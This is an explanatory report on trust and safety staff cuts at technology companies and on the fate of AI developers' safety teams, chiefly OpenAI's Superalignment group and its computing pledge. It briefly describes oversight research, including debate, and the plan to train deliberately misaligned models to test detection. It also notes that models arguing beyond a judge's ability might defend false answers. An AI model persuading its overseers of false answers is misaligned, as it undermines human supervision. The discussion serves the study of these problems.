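# Trust and safety cuts and the division of AI safety spending between present harms and future risks

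## What do trust and safety teams do, and how does long-term safety research differ?

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for the work of protecting people from abuse on a live product. A trust and safety team writes the rules against abuse, enforces them, investigates misuse and responds when users are harmed. Social networks, video sites, dating apps and AI chatbot developers all have such teams.

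AI developers also employ people to do long-term safety research, which aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's. Much of it is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

The two kinds of work ended up in one argument largely because of timing. Meta, Google, Microsoft and others laid off trust and safety staff in repeated rounds, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, while AI developers were publicising their research on future dangers. Critics say the research took money or attention away from present harms, which are those that products already cause, such as harassment, fraud, sexual abuse imagery, bias and encouragement of self-harm. The future dangers are mostly catastrophic risks, meaning possible mass casualties or loss of human control through AI. The alleged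 effect is called crowding out, where one activity receives less money, staff or attention because another receives more. One budget falling while another rises doesn't by itself show crowding out, since the two changes may be unrelated.

### One abuse report, start to finish

Suppose a student sees a classmate's post on a social network threatening to bring a gun to school, and she reports it. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes what usually happens next. For the report, the UK communications regulator spent two years in discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

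A policy team has already banned threats of violence in the public community standards. It has often also written a longer internal guide with definitions, exceptions and examples, because the public version leaves too many cases unclear. In this case the student reported the threat, though software might have detected it first. Many services compare uploads with databases of known illegal material before publication and block any copies. Classifiers, which are AI models trained on past human decisions, then flag new material that looks like a breach and give each item a confidence score.

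The post now joins a queue. Moderators rarely reach it at once, so an algorithm ranks the queue by likely severity or by audience, and the post may stay visible in the meantime. The moderator who reads it may work for the company or for a subcontractor. *Key Functions and Roles*, published by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's membership body, states that moderators usually sit within an operations team, which manages the subcontractor if the company outsources the reviewing.

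If the moderator finds a breach, the company takes the post down and may penalise its author. The options in TSPA's *Content Moderation Simulation* include temporary suspensions, permanent bans, rate limits, the loss of particular features, and shadow bans (the user can still post, but other people mostly don't see the posts). The author can typically appeal. On some services, the student can also appeal if the moderator leaves the post up.

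Someone then has to decide whether to call the police. TSPA's *Law Enforcement Referral* explains that US law requires companies to report confirmed child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to law enforcement. For many other harms, including a threat like this one, no law requires a referral and the company sets its own threshold. Staff weigh how credible and specific the threat is, how close the danger is, and whether police could act on the information. An investigator looks through the user's other posts and sends the police the text, user name, IP address and time of upload.

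The last step is a change to the product. Researchers and analysts who see the same abuse recurring report it to policy writers and engineers, and their findings often lead to new rules, enforcement processes or features, according to TSPA's *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*. With abuse imagery, this process is nearly mechanical. NCMEC's analysts label each reported file and compute a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets platforms recognise the same file later. According to Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*, NCMEC fast-tracked over 51,000 reports in 2024, either because they were urgent or because a child faced immediate danger.

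### When the product is a chatbot

Chatbot conversations are private, and the company's own model writes part of each one. There is no public post to take down, and usually no one else sees the conversation who could report it, so companies rely mostly on software to detect dangerous text.

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The company has one set of rules for what users may do and another for how the model should behave. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with violence, so some enforcement happens before any reviewer knows about the conversation. OpenAI also scans what users write and do, using classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context, including the user's behaviour over time, because a message that looks harmless alone may be part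 of a worrying pattern. Users who are penalised lose their account and any duplicates, but they can appeal. OpenAI notifies police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to other people.

Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, pointed out that the company's own description left out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a case that had gone through almost all of these steps. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, had described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the suspect's account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it. Staff did not refer it to police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. Canadian police allege that she killed eight people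 and injured about 25 in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today.

So the detection software worked on the first account, but people still had to set the threshold for referring a user to law enforcement, and OpenAI's own staff disagreed about it. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting in summer 2025 at which investigators pressed for far more referrals than the 15 to 30 the company typically made in a year, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made over 200. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no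 baseline for that number. If the *Journal*'s figure counts the same thing, OpenAI made more referrals in those three months than it would have made in six years at the old rate.

In this setting, changing the product means changing what the model will answer. OpenAI has announced that it will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers even when nothing suggests violent intent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

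Hash matching recognises known pictures that people upload, but a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file, so companies with image generators also have to screen requests and classify outputs. The legal duty to report abuse imagery applies to AI developers too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026.

### What a long-term safety researcher does

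Long-term safety researchers have no queue to work through. Some study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than the people checking it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain why this is a problem in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which argues that the term "AI safety" should cover work on bias as much as work on catastrophe. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, which is useful because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Once the answers are too advanced for the raters to judge, the ratings carry little information.

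One proposed remedy is debate. The model answers a question, a second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the answer, and the model defends it. The human supervisor, who could not have assessed the answer alone, decides which side won, and the developer uses the verdict to train the model.

The model might write ten thousand lines of software and claim that the code is secure. The supervisor can't check all of it, but if the opponent points to one function and says that it leaks passwords, she may only have to check that function. To test whether this helps, researchers who know the answers to some questions could put them to judges who don't, and count how often a debate leads the judges to the right answer. Researchers hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, but this might not hold for models that argue much better than the judge can judge. This work doesn't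 start with a user's complaint, and a good result would be a paper and perhaps a training method rather than immediate protection for users.

Two other kinds of team fall somewhere between this researcher and the moderator. A responsible AI team, which some companies call an AI ethics team, studies and reduces bias, unfairness and other social harms of AI products. Its members may use datasets and experiments, much as the debate researcher does, but to study harms that already exist. For example, they might test whether a hiring tool scores equally qualified men and women differently.

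The work of AI safeguards teams is closer to content moderation than to long-term safety research. Safeguards are the classifiers, monitoring, account bans and usage rules that limit misuse of a deployed AI model. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, describes a team of policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering staff. Many of these roles could also exist at a social network, but this team also influences how the company trains the model and tests it for harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, work out who the user was and what they were doing, ban the accounts, and use the findings to strengthen defences. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, other teams research future risks, such as AI systems that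 carry out AI research autonomously.

### Two distinctions, four boxes

Moderators and alignment researchers differ both in when the harms they deal with occur and in the kind of work they do. Moderators do operational work on present harms, while alignment researchers do research on future ones. People who argue about these priorities often talk as if these two differences were one.

| | Operations | Research |
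| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm now | Reviewing a reported threat; banning the accounts behind an influence campaign | Measuring bias in a hiring tool; studying how a chatbot affects users in distress |
| Harm later | Testing each new model for dangerous abilities; blocking requests that could lead to mass casualties | Debate and other forms of scalable oversight; studying whether AI could do AI research autonomously |

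OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a good example of present-day operations. Investigators started from AI-generated social media posts, traced them to a self-described expert community with copied academic work on its website, and banned a cluster of accounts that originated in Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

Research on present harms includes most deployment-stage research, which asks how an AI system behaves and what it does to people once it is in use. (Most rather than all, because a researcher could also study deployed systems for early signs that people are losing control of them.)

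Debates about safety spending tend to overlook operational work against future harm. Staff have to check whether each new model can give instructions for making dangerous chemicals, for example, and watch for users who ask for them. This work is repetitive and has deadlines. It also uses some of the same systems as ordinary moderation. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit weapons development and harassment in the same list, and the company describes a single process of detection, review and bans for violations.

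The time labels are unreliable. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that "short term" poorly describes bias and discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and that "long term" poorly describes failures of control that could do significant harm within a decade.

A reorganisation can change which harms a company addresses, what kind of work it does, or both. A company that closes a bias research group and opens an alignment group has moved from present harm to future harm while still funding research. If it replaces moderators with engineers who build classifiers against the same abuse, only the kind of work changes. Dismissing moderators and hiring alignment researchers changes both, and the swap alone doesn't show which change mattered to the managers.

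### Who pays for what

Content review is a running cost. Ofcom says that adding moderators shortens the time harmful material stays up but makes the service more expensive to run. The company pays wages to its own reviewers and fees to contractors, and it needs more of both as the service grows and reports increase, unless software takes over some of the work. Ofcom also notes that companies may see diminishing returns, because a well-ranked queue puts the worst cases first and each extra moderator works on milder ones. A finance department looking for savings can use that argument, whether or not it holds for a given service.

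Research costs salaries plus R&D compute, the computing power that a company uses to develop and study models, as opposed to serving customers. A debate experiment needs two copies of a model working through a great many questions, and perhaps a training run afterwards. The same chips could be training the next product. On the face of it, then, an alignment team's closest competitor for resources is another research team at the same company, and the moderation budget is some way off. (Classifiers that screen live conversations also use computing power, but as part of the cost of serving customers.)

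Some AI safety funding never passes through a technology company. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention that AI safety has grown as a funding area for grantmaking bodies. A foundation's grant to a university alignment group can't have come out of a social network's moderation budget, though the foundation could have spent the money on bias research instead.

### Three versions of the claim

Bristow and colleagues describe critics' complaint that resources devoted to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction, divert attention and funding from pressing social harms. They add that people on the other side sometimes dispute whether the imbalance exists. The critics' claim is that companies, funders and regulators would have given more to present harms if they had given less to future risks. People who make this claim may mean any of three things, each of which requires a different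 kind of evidence.

The money version of the claim is that someone spent less on present harms in order to spend more on future ones. It requires a single payer, or at least a traceable link between two payers, and the evidence to confirm or refute it would be budgets, headcounts and compute allocations. Layoffs at a social network in the same year as hiring at an unrelated AI developer don't establish it.

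The claim about attention can be true even if no money moved. It concerns competition for legislators' time, news coverage, academic interest and students' career choices, all of which are limited. Bristow and colleagues summarise critics who say the conversation has been "hijacked", distracting regulators, academics and funders from current harms, and who see the other camp as better at recruiting college students. Researchers could look for evidence of this shift in news coverage, legislation and published papers.

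In the cover version, talk of future risk makes a company look responsible while it cuts protection for its present users. The company may spend very little on the research itself. The money version requires the research to have absorbed real funds, yet critics often conflate the two. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that some researchers suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that now "invest heavily in (or at least pay lip service to)" concerns about alignment. Heavy investment would support the money version, while lip service would support the cover version. Testing the cover version requires finding out a company's motives, which is harder than reading its budget. If a company cut its moderators purely to save money, the money version is false for that company, but the cover version could still be true.

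## How far have technology companies cut trust and safety staff, and why?

Few technology companies publish how many trust and safety staff they employ. Most of what outsiders know about the layoffs of 2022 to 2024 comes from former employees, leaked recordings and company spokespeople. More is known about X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok because regulators have made both disclose staff numbers. X has lost more than half its content moderators since late 2023, and TikTok has lost about two fifths of its moderators covering the European Union since 2024.

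### Twitter after the sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off thousands of its employees the following month. Duffy reported for CNN in *‘It’s an especially bad time’* that the layoffs included people who worked on security, public policy and human rights. Musk had closed the company's ethical AI team a few days before the layoffs. Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that the team's members had expected this and rushed to release months of research on AI ethics and disinformation before he took over.

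Detailed figures emerged only because of an Australian inquiry into hate speech. In June 2023 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent X Corp., the platform's owner, a legal notice requiring it to explain how it enforced its rules on hateful conduct. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* summarises the company's replies, which cover the period from the sale to May 2023.

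| Group of staff | Change after the sale |
| --- | --- |
| All trust and safety staff, worldwide | −30% |
| Trust and safety staff, Asia-Pacific | −45% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly by X | −52% |
| Public policy staff, worldwide | −78% |
| Public policy staff, Australia | −100% |

X reported cutting its trust and safety staff by 30% overall, but by 80% among the engineers who build and maintain the tools that detect abuse. It also reported a 52% cut to in-house moderators, which leaves out moderators who work for contractors. Because the cuts to engineers and in-house moderators were both far above 30%, X must have cut the rest of the staff by less than 30%. Many of the rest were presumably contracted reviewers, though eSafety's announcement gives only percentages, not headcounts.

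X supplied all these numbers itself, somewhat reluctantly. eSafety extended the deadline twice and still found several answers "incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant", after which X corrected some of them. The regulator formally notified X that it had failed to comply. Australia's Federal Court ordered X to pay A$650,000 over a separate notice about child sexual exploitation material, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*.

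### Microsoft, Twitch, Meta and Google

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team during layoffs of about 10,000 people in early 2023, dismissing some members and moving others into product teams. It was a responsible AI team that advised product staff on applying the company's AI principles, so its closure was a different kind of cut from the loss of moderators at Twitter. Platformer first reported the closure that March, and follow-up reports by Bove and Duffy don't give the team's size.

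Microsoft replied that "hundreds" of its employees still worked on these issues, some of them in newer responsible AI teams that had grown. Both accounts may be true, since a company can close a central team and employ more people on the subject elsewhere. But it then loses a group of ethicists outside the product teams, who are perhaps freer to object to a launch than someone who reports to the manager in charge of it.

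Amazon's streaming service Twitch cut staff in the same month. Bove, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon laid off Twitch's ethical AI unit. Duffy learned from former employees and public social media posts that the layoffs also included other trust and safety staff. Twitch declined to comment beyond its blog post announcing layoffs, and no one has said how many of these staff were cut.

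In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of around two dozen engineers and ethics researchers. That number may overstate how many people the company lost, because Meta told Bove that most of them still worked there and had moved to product teams.

Google's cuts are the hardest to measure. The *Financial Times* reported that Google had cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs. A Google spokesperson called the report inaccurate and said the company was still investing in those teams. The repeated layoffs that Platformer described also included Google, again with no figure. These reports are enough to conclude that Google cut some people, but not to estimate what share of its trust and safety group they made up.

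### Moderator counts under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the only regular series of moderator numbers. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must report at least every six months on their moderation teams, including qualifications and language skills, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Companies must break down their moderation capacity by the EU's 24 official languages, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains.

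| Platform | Period or date of report | Moderators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | November 2023 | 2,294 |
| X | April to September 2024 | 1,275 |
| X | Second half of 2025 | 1,059 |
| TikTok | October to December 2023 | 6,287 |
| TikTok | First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| TikTok | Second half of 2024 | 5,807 |
| TikTok | Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| TikTok | First half of 2026 | 3,738 |

X's figures for 2023 and 2025 come from Social Media Today. The 2024 figure comes from X's own report, with the year inferred from its reporting period. TikTok's first two counts come from Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024), and the 5,807 figure comes from The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). Social Media Today gives the latest count and reports that it is 64 higher than the previous one, so the previous count was 3,674.

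TikTok counts people who moderate content in the EU, while X says its 1,275 people handle reports from all over the world. Press reports sometimes wrongly call them X's EU moderators. Dividing that total by X's EU users would make the platform look better staffed than it is. Of the 1,275, 1,117 worked primarily in English, 15 in Spanish, one in Italian and one in Bulgarian.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and identifies several more ways the staffing figures can mislead. A moderator who speaks three languages can appear three times in the language table, so adding up the rows overstates the number of moderators. X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had in total. Facebook and Instagram share one pool of staff, some of whom also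 review Spanish or Portuguese posts from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without listing their languages or explaining what they do.

Comparing one company with its own past is safer but can still mislead. The Commission changed the reporting format in July 2025, between TikTok's counts of 5,807 and 3,674, so some of the fall could come from a change in how TikTok counts. Because TikTok also laid off many people in the same period, a change in method is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

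X's moderator count fell by 54% after November 2023, a year after the layoffs that most accounts of Twitter focus on. Early in that decline, the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* put the reduction at almost 20% and noted that X had gone from covering 11 EU languages to 7. The four it dropped were Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish, according to Euronews (2024). X's later report listed one person for each of those languages who could work in it as a second language.

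INACH, a network of organisations that monitor online hate, compared reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube for 2024 and 2025 and found that all four had little capacity to moderate less widely spoken languages. A company's total number of moderators can also hide cuts in more widely spoken languages. Kroet reported that TikTok's total rose slightly in early 2024 while the company reduced its English, French and German moderators and added people who weren't assigned to a language.

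### TikTok in London, Dublin and Asia

More than 400 trust and safety employees left TikTok's London offices in 2025, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*, a Romanian article relaying reporting by the *Independent*. On 1 July 2026, the company announced that it would cut about 300 jobs in Ireland and consult staff in other, unnamed countries. Reports from affected employees in Malaysia appeared the same day. TikTok also cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore, where it had laid off at least a dozen people in February 2025. It would not say how many jobs it cut there in 2026, according to Lo's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*.

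Adding these numbers gives a poor estimate of the total. More than 450 people lost their jobs in Indonesia at about the same time, but they were technology staff rather than moderators, and worked in TikTok's shopping business, which includes the retailer Tokopedia. In Dublin, TikTok promised hundreds of new specialist posts and said it would look for chances to redeploy staff. If it keeps that promise, the net loss there could be well below 300, although the new jobs may not go to the moderators who lose theirs.

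The location of a layoff is also a poor guide to which users it affects. TikTok sends content to moderators by language, not region, according to Capital, so a post from Ireland may reach a reviewer in another country. Cuts in London could therefore have lowered the EU count, even though the United Kingdom is outside the EU. The latest count, 3,738, covers the first half of 2026, so it predates the Dublin announcement.

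Over roughly eighteen months, TikTok's reported monthly users in the EU rose from 159 million to 189 million, while its reported number of moderators fell from 5,807 to 3,738. The number of users per moderator rose from about 27,000 to about 51,000.

### TikTok's automation figures

TikTok says that software now does most of the removing. It has published several versions of this claim:

- In January to April 2026, automated technology identified and deleted 97% of the material that TikTok removed, according to Capital.
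- In the EU, the company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, as Social Media Today reported.
- Worldwide, it removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, and automated systems detected and took down 152.6 million of those, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 87%. The company later reinstated 8.4 million videos.

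The three figures cover different periods and territories, which may explain why they differ. But all three are shares of what TikTok removed, and such a share can rise without any improvement in the software. If software removes 90 videos a day and people remove 10, the automated share is 90%. If the company then lays off half the people and their removals fall to 5, the share rises to almost 95%, even though the software catches no more than before and five more bad videos a day stay online.

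A better test of whether software can replace moderators is recall, the share of all rule-breaking material that the system catches. Precision is the share of its decisions that were right, which TikTok puts at 97.6%. Trujillo and colleagues list TikTok's self-reported recall for the second half of 2025 as 93.8%. Social Media Today gives the same figure for the same period, but as the share of violating content that TikTok's systems acted on without human review. The match may be a coincidence, but it would also arise if TikTok had treated the material it removed as all the violating material there was. Recall calculated that way would leave out everything that both the software and the moderators missed.

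Other companies evidently use other definitions. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for its users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, and such different figures are very unlikely to come from similar calculations on similar systems. TikTok's data show that software makes most of its removals, but until companies explain how they calculate these figures, the data don't show how much of the dismissed moderators' work the software has taken over.

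### Why companies made the cuts

Cost is the best-supported explanation for the cuts of 2022 and 2023, when technology companies were laying off people in nearly every department. Bove put the industry's total layoffs at more than 300,000 since the previous year. Trust and safety staff and ethicists don't directly earn the company money, so they are vulnerable when managers look for savings. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a related argument when he said he wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles". Most companies haven't published the figures needed to compare safety staff's losses with those of the whole workforce, so it is unclear whether their managers singled out safety staff.

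Saving money doesn't explain why companies became willing in 2023 to cut teams they had spent years building. Duffy collected several suggestions. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, thought that chief executives had begun to doubt whether the spending was worthwhile, since the criticism continued however much they spent. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, said that Twitter had made cuts easier for other companies by going first. US lawmakers had also passed few new rules that would have made such cuts risky. These are informed guesses by outsiders, and they are reasonably consistent with one another.

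X attributed its smaller moderation team in 2024 to automation. Zizola, an X representative, told Euronews that the company's trust and safety department had found automated tools "more effective" than human staff, and that X had hired more people for its threat disruption team. If so, some of the decline in moderators was a shift to other safety jobs that the moderator count leaves out. But a year earlier, X had told the Australian regulator that it had shed 80% of its trust and safety engineers. A company that planned to rely on software would probably keep the people who build it. X may have rehired since then, or bought tools from outside. Without evidence of either, automation looks at least partly like a justification X came up with after the cuts had already saved it money.

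The evidence on whether AI explains TikTok's cuts is more mixed. Capital presents the 2026 layoffs as a move towards AI moderation, and TikTok mentioned new technology in its statement on Ireland. But when Lo asked about Singapore, TikTok cited "centralising portions of our workforce within key operating hubs" and did not attribute the cuts to AI. Some moderators doubt that the software is ready. One said that tools trained to spot weapons mistake hand gestures for guns. Meta has also moved moderation work to automated systems in 2026.

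Companies may also be cutting staff because they are moving the work to other places or other employers, as TikTok's talk of hubs suggests. A former Twitch employee told Duffy that the company had expanded its outsourced review of abuse reports shortly before the layoffs, and seemed comfortable cutting its own staff as a result. The employee thought this was a poor fit for Twitch, because abuse on a live stream has to be dealt with as it happens. Contractors can review reports, but they are less useful for deciding what the rules should be, which some of the departing staff had been doing.

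Relocation can also make layoffs a misleading measure of cuts. If a company closes an office in London and hires the same number of reviewers in a cheaper city, newspapers will report hundreds of layoffs while its moderation capacity stays the same. In its DSA figures, TikTok counts the people who moderate EU content, so moving their jobs to another office shouldn't in principle reduce the number. Yet that number fell by 41% from its 2024 peak. Relocation may therefore explain some individual layoffs, but probably not the overall decline.

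In July 2025, Platformer stressed political pressure as the explanation. It described a sustained campaign by American conservatives against moderation, including congressional hearings at which Representative Jim Jordan attacked companies for discussing content removals with the Biden administration. Musk's example also encouraged Zuckerberg to follow, though more cautiously. The clearest results were rule changes. Meta, for instance, loosened its policies on hate speech against women, immigrants and transgender people. A company that bans less needs fewer people to enforce the bans, so political pressure may have reduced staffing indirectly. However, Platformer doesn't tie a particular layoff to a particular hearing or threat.

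Governments have also pushed companies to do more trust and safety work. Workers in the field told Platformer that new laws had forced their employers to pay more attention to child safety, and that their daily jobs had changed less than one would think from the headlines. Platformer argues that even the DSA contributed to the retreat, because it turned trust and safety into legal compliance. In its account, companies then concentrated on satisfying European regulators and could relax in the United States, where the legal requirements were weaker. This is a plausible explanation for cuts to voluntary work, but a weaker one for TikTok, whose number of EU moderators fell while the DSA was in force.

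### Whether the money went to long-term safety

None of the reporting on these layoffs links a cut to spending on long-term safety research. Where AI is mentioned as a rival for resources, the rival is AI products. The clearest example is Microsoft, where executives told the ethics team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI's technology in the company's products as fast as possible, according to a recording leaked to Platformer and described by Bove. Calls to slow down for ethical reasons were unwelcome. Speaking about the industry in general, Jevin West, an information scientist at the University of Washington, told Duffy that companies in a close race probably didn't want teams that held them back.

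Musk's conduct at Twitter is closer to what critics of long-term safety have in mind. In March 2023, about four months after closing Twitter's ethical AI team, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. He was also reportedly recruiting people to build a rival to ChatGPT. A critic could fairly say that his public concern about future AI was hard to reconcile with his treatment of a team working on present harms. But signing the letter cost him no money, and the recruiting was for a product, not safety work.

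Most of the other cuts happened at companies that could hardly have moved the savings into long-term AI safety research, because Twitter, Twitch and TikTok were social platforms without a large programme of such research. The critics' claim that money moved from one kind of work to the other is easier to test at OpenAI, which pays for both and has closed several of its own safety teams, or at Google, which runs YouTube and also employs alignment researchers. But nobody has published how many trust and safety staff Google cut or what it did with the savings.

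## What happened to the safety teams inside AI developers?

If AI developers had paid for work on future risks by cutting work on present harms, the teams that study future risks should have grown, or at least survived. OpenAI is the best place to check, because it employs staff for both kinds of work and many of its former employees talk to journalists. It closed its best-known long-term safety team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, and has since closed two smaller teams with related aims. Reports conflict on whether a fourth team still exists. Anthropic seems to have been adding safety staff. Outsiders know much less about xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

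### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, test whether they could trust it, and then run it at huge scale to do the rest of the work. As part of the testing, they would train misaligned models and see whether their methods detected the misalignment.

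The plan needed a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

This promise was looser than it sounded. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised share would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem, not to one team, and expected many teams to contribute. No one set a schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

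Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reset every quarter. The team could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. OODA Loop reports that a team member said OpenAI often refused requests for a fraction of the promised amount. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

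OpenAI closed the team before the first year was over, and none of these reports cites any accounting of what the company has spent on the problem since. A figure of 1% or 2% in the first year could simply reflect the slowest schedule, and the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI could still show that it kept the promise, if it did, by publishing the total. It didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

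Kahn's sources don't say who got the computing power instead. Leike complained when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nobody has suggested that OpenAI gave the computing power to the people who investigate abuse of ChatGPT, and they probably would have had little use for it.

Office politics probably played a part too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back after the staff revolted. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share of the chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse from then on. Another said the team had been short of it from the beginning.

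### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the team would become part of broader research efforts.

Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike by describing a different approach to safety, with much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make later, more powerful models safe. This would move effort from research to operations while still partly addressing future harm. The choice is defensible because researchers can learn things from testing a real model that they can't learn from theory. It also suits a company that wants to launch products, because testing is easier to schedule around a release date than open-ended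 research.

Three months later Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo no longer had inside access, and the figure depends on whom he counted. Still, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left. If all eleven were among his 30, they account for most of the 14 departures that his estimate implies.

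Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", not as a coordinated walkout. OpenAI therefore didn't dismiss these people, though it did choose the priorities that some of them objected to. His estimate also leaves out any replacements the company hired. Some of those who left stayed in the field, including Leike and the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, who both went to Anthropic, a rival developer.

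*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) treated the closure as evidence that the company had stopped caring about catastrophic risk. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, ruled out other explanations. He argued that the team's leaders were unlikely to be trying to protect obsolete jobs, because both could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. He also thought OpenAI's earlier concern had been sincere, because companies with dangerous products normally play down the danger.

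The second argument is relevant to whether OpenAI's talk of future risk was mainly for show, but it doesn't settle the question. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise that power, and a company that cared only about appearances might well promise 20% and deliver 2%.

Altman's later remarks fit Salib's reading better. Tech Brew reports that Altman distanced himself from much "traditional AI-safety stuff" when he spoke to the *New Yorker*, which a chief executive who wanted to look worried about future AI is unlikely to have done.

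### OpenAI's trust and safety division

One episode at OpenAI does resemble what the critics describe. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, the same month the company announced its Superalignment team. By December OpenAI had stopped looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays reporting by The Information. Safety Systems would work on the safe deployment of models, Superalignment on AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness on safety assessments of the company's large general-purpose models. On paper, the old division had protected current users, while two of the three new teams were concerned largely with future dangers.

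The staff may not have moved in the same way. Superalignment was already five months old, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) had reported Leike's statement that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined it. Abuse investigators probably didn't become alignment researchers. OpenAI had also said in July that the new team was in addition to its existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. Without staff numbers for the old division and its successors, outsiders can't tell whether fewer people were dealing with abuse after the change. One of the teams that appeared to gain from the change had closed by the following May.

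Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, later described the company's safety groups during the court case between Musk and Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, the preparedness and alignment teams, a model policy team that writes the rules for how models should behave, and other teams focused on investigations. Several of these groups protect present users. The list doesn't give each team's headcount or mention a separate team for users' wellbeing, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has assigned more or fewer people to help users in distress.

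### Mission Alignment and AGI Readiness

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the wider world were for AGI. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company had disbanded two safety teams. Kolter said other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

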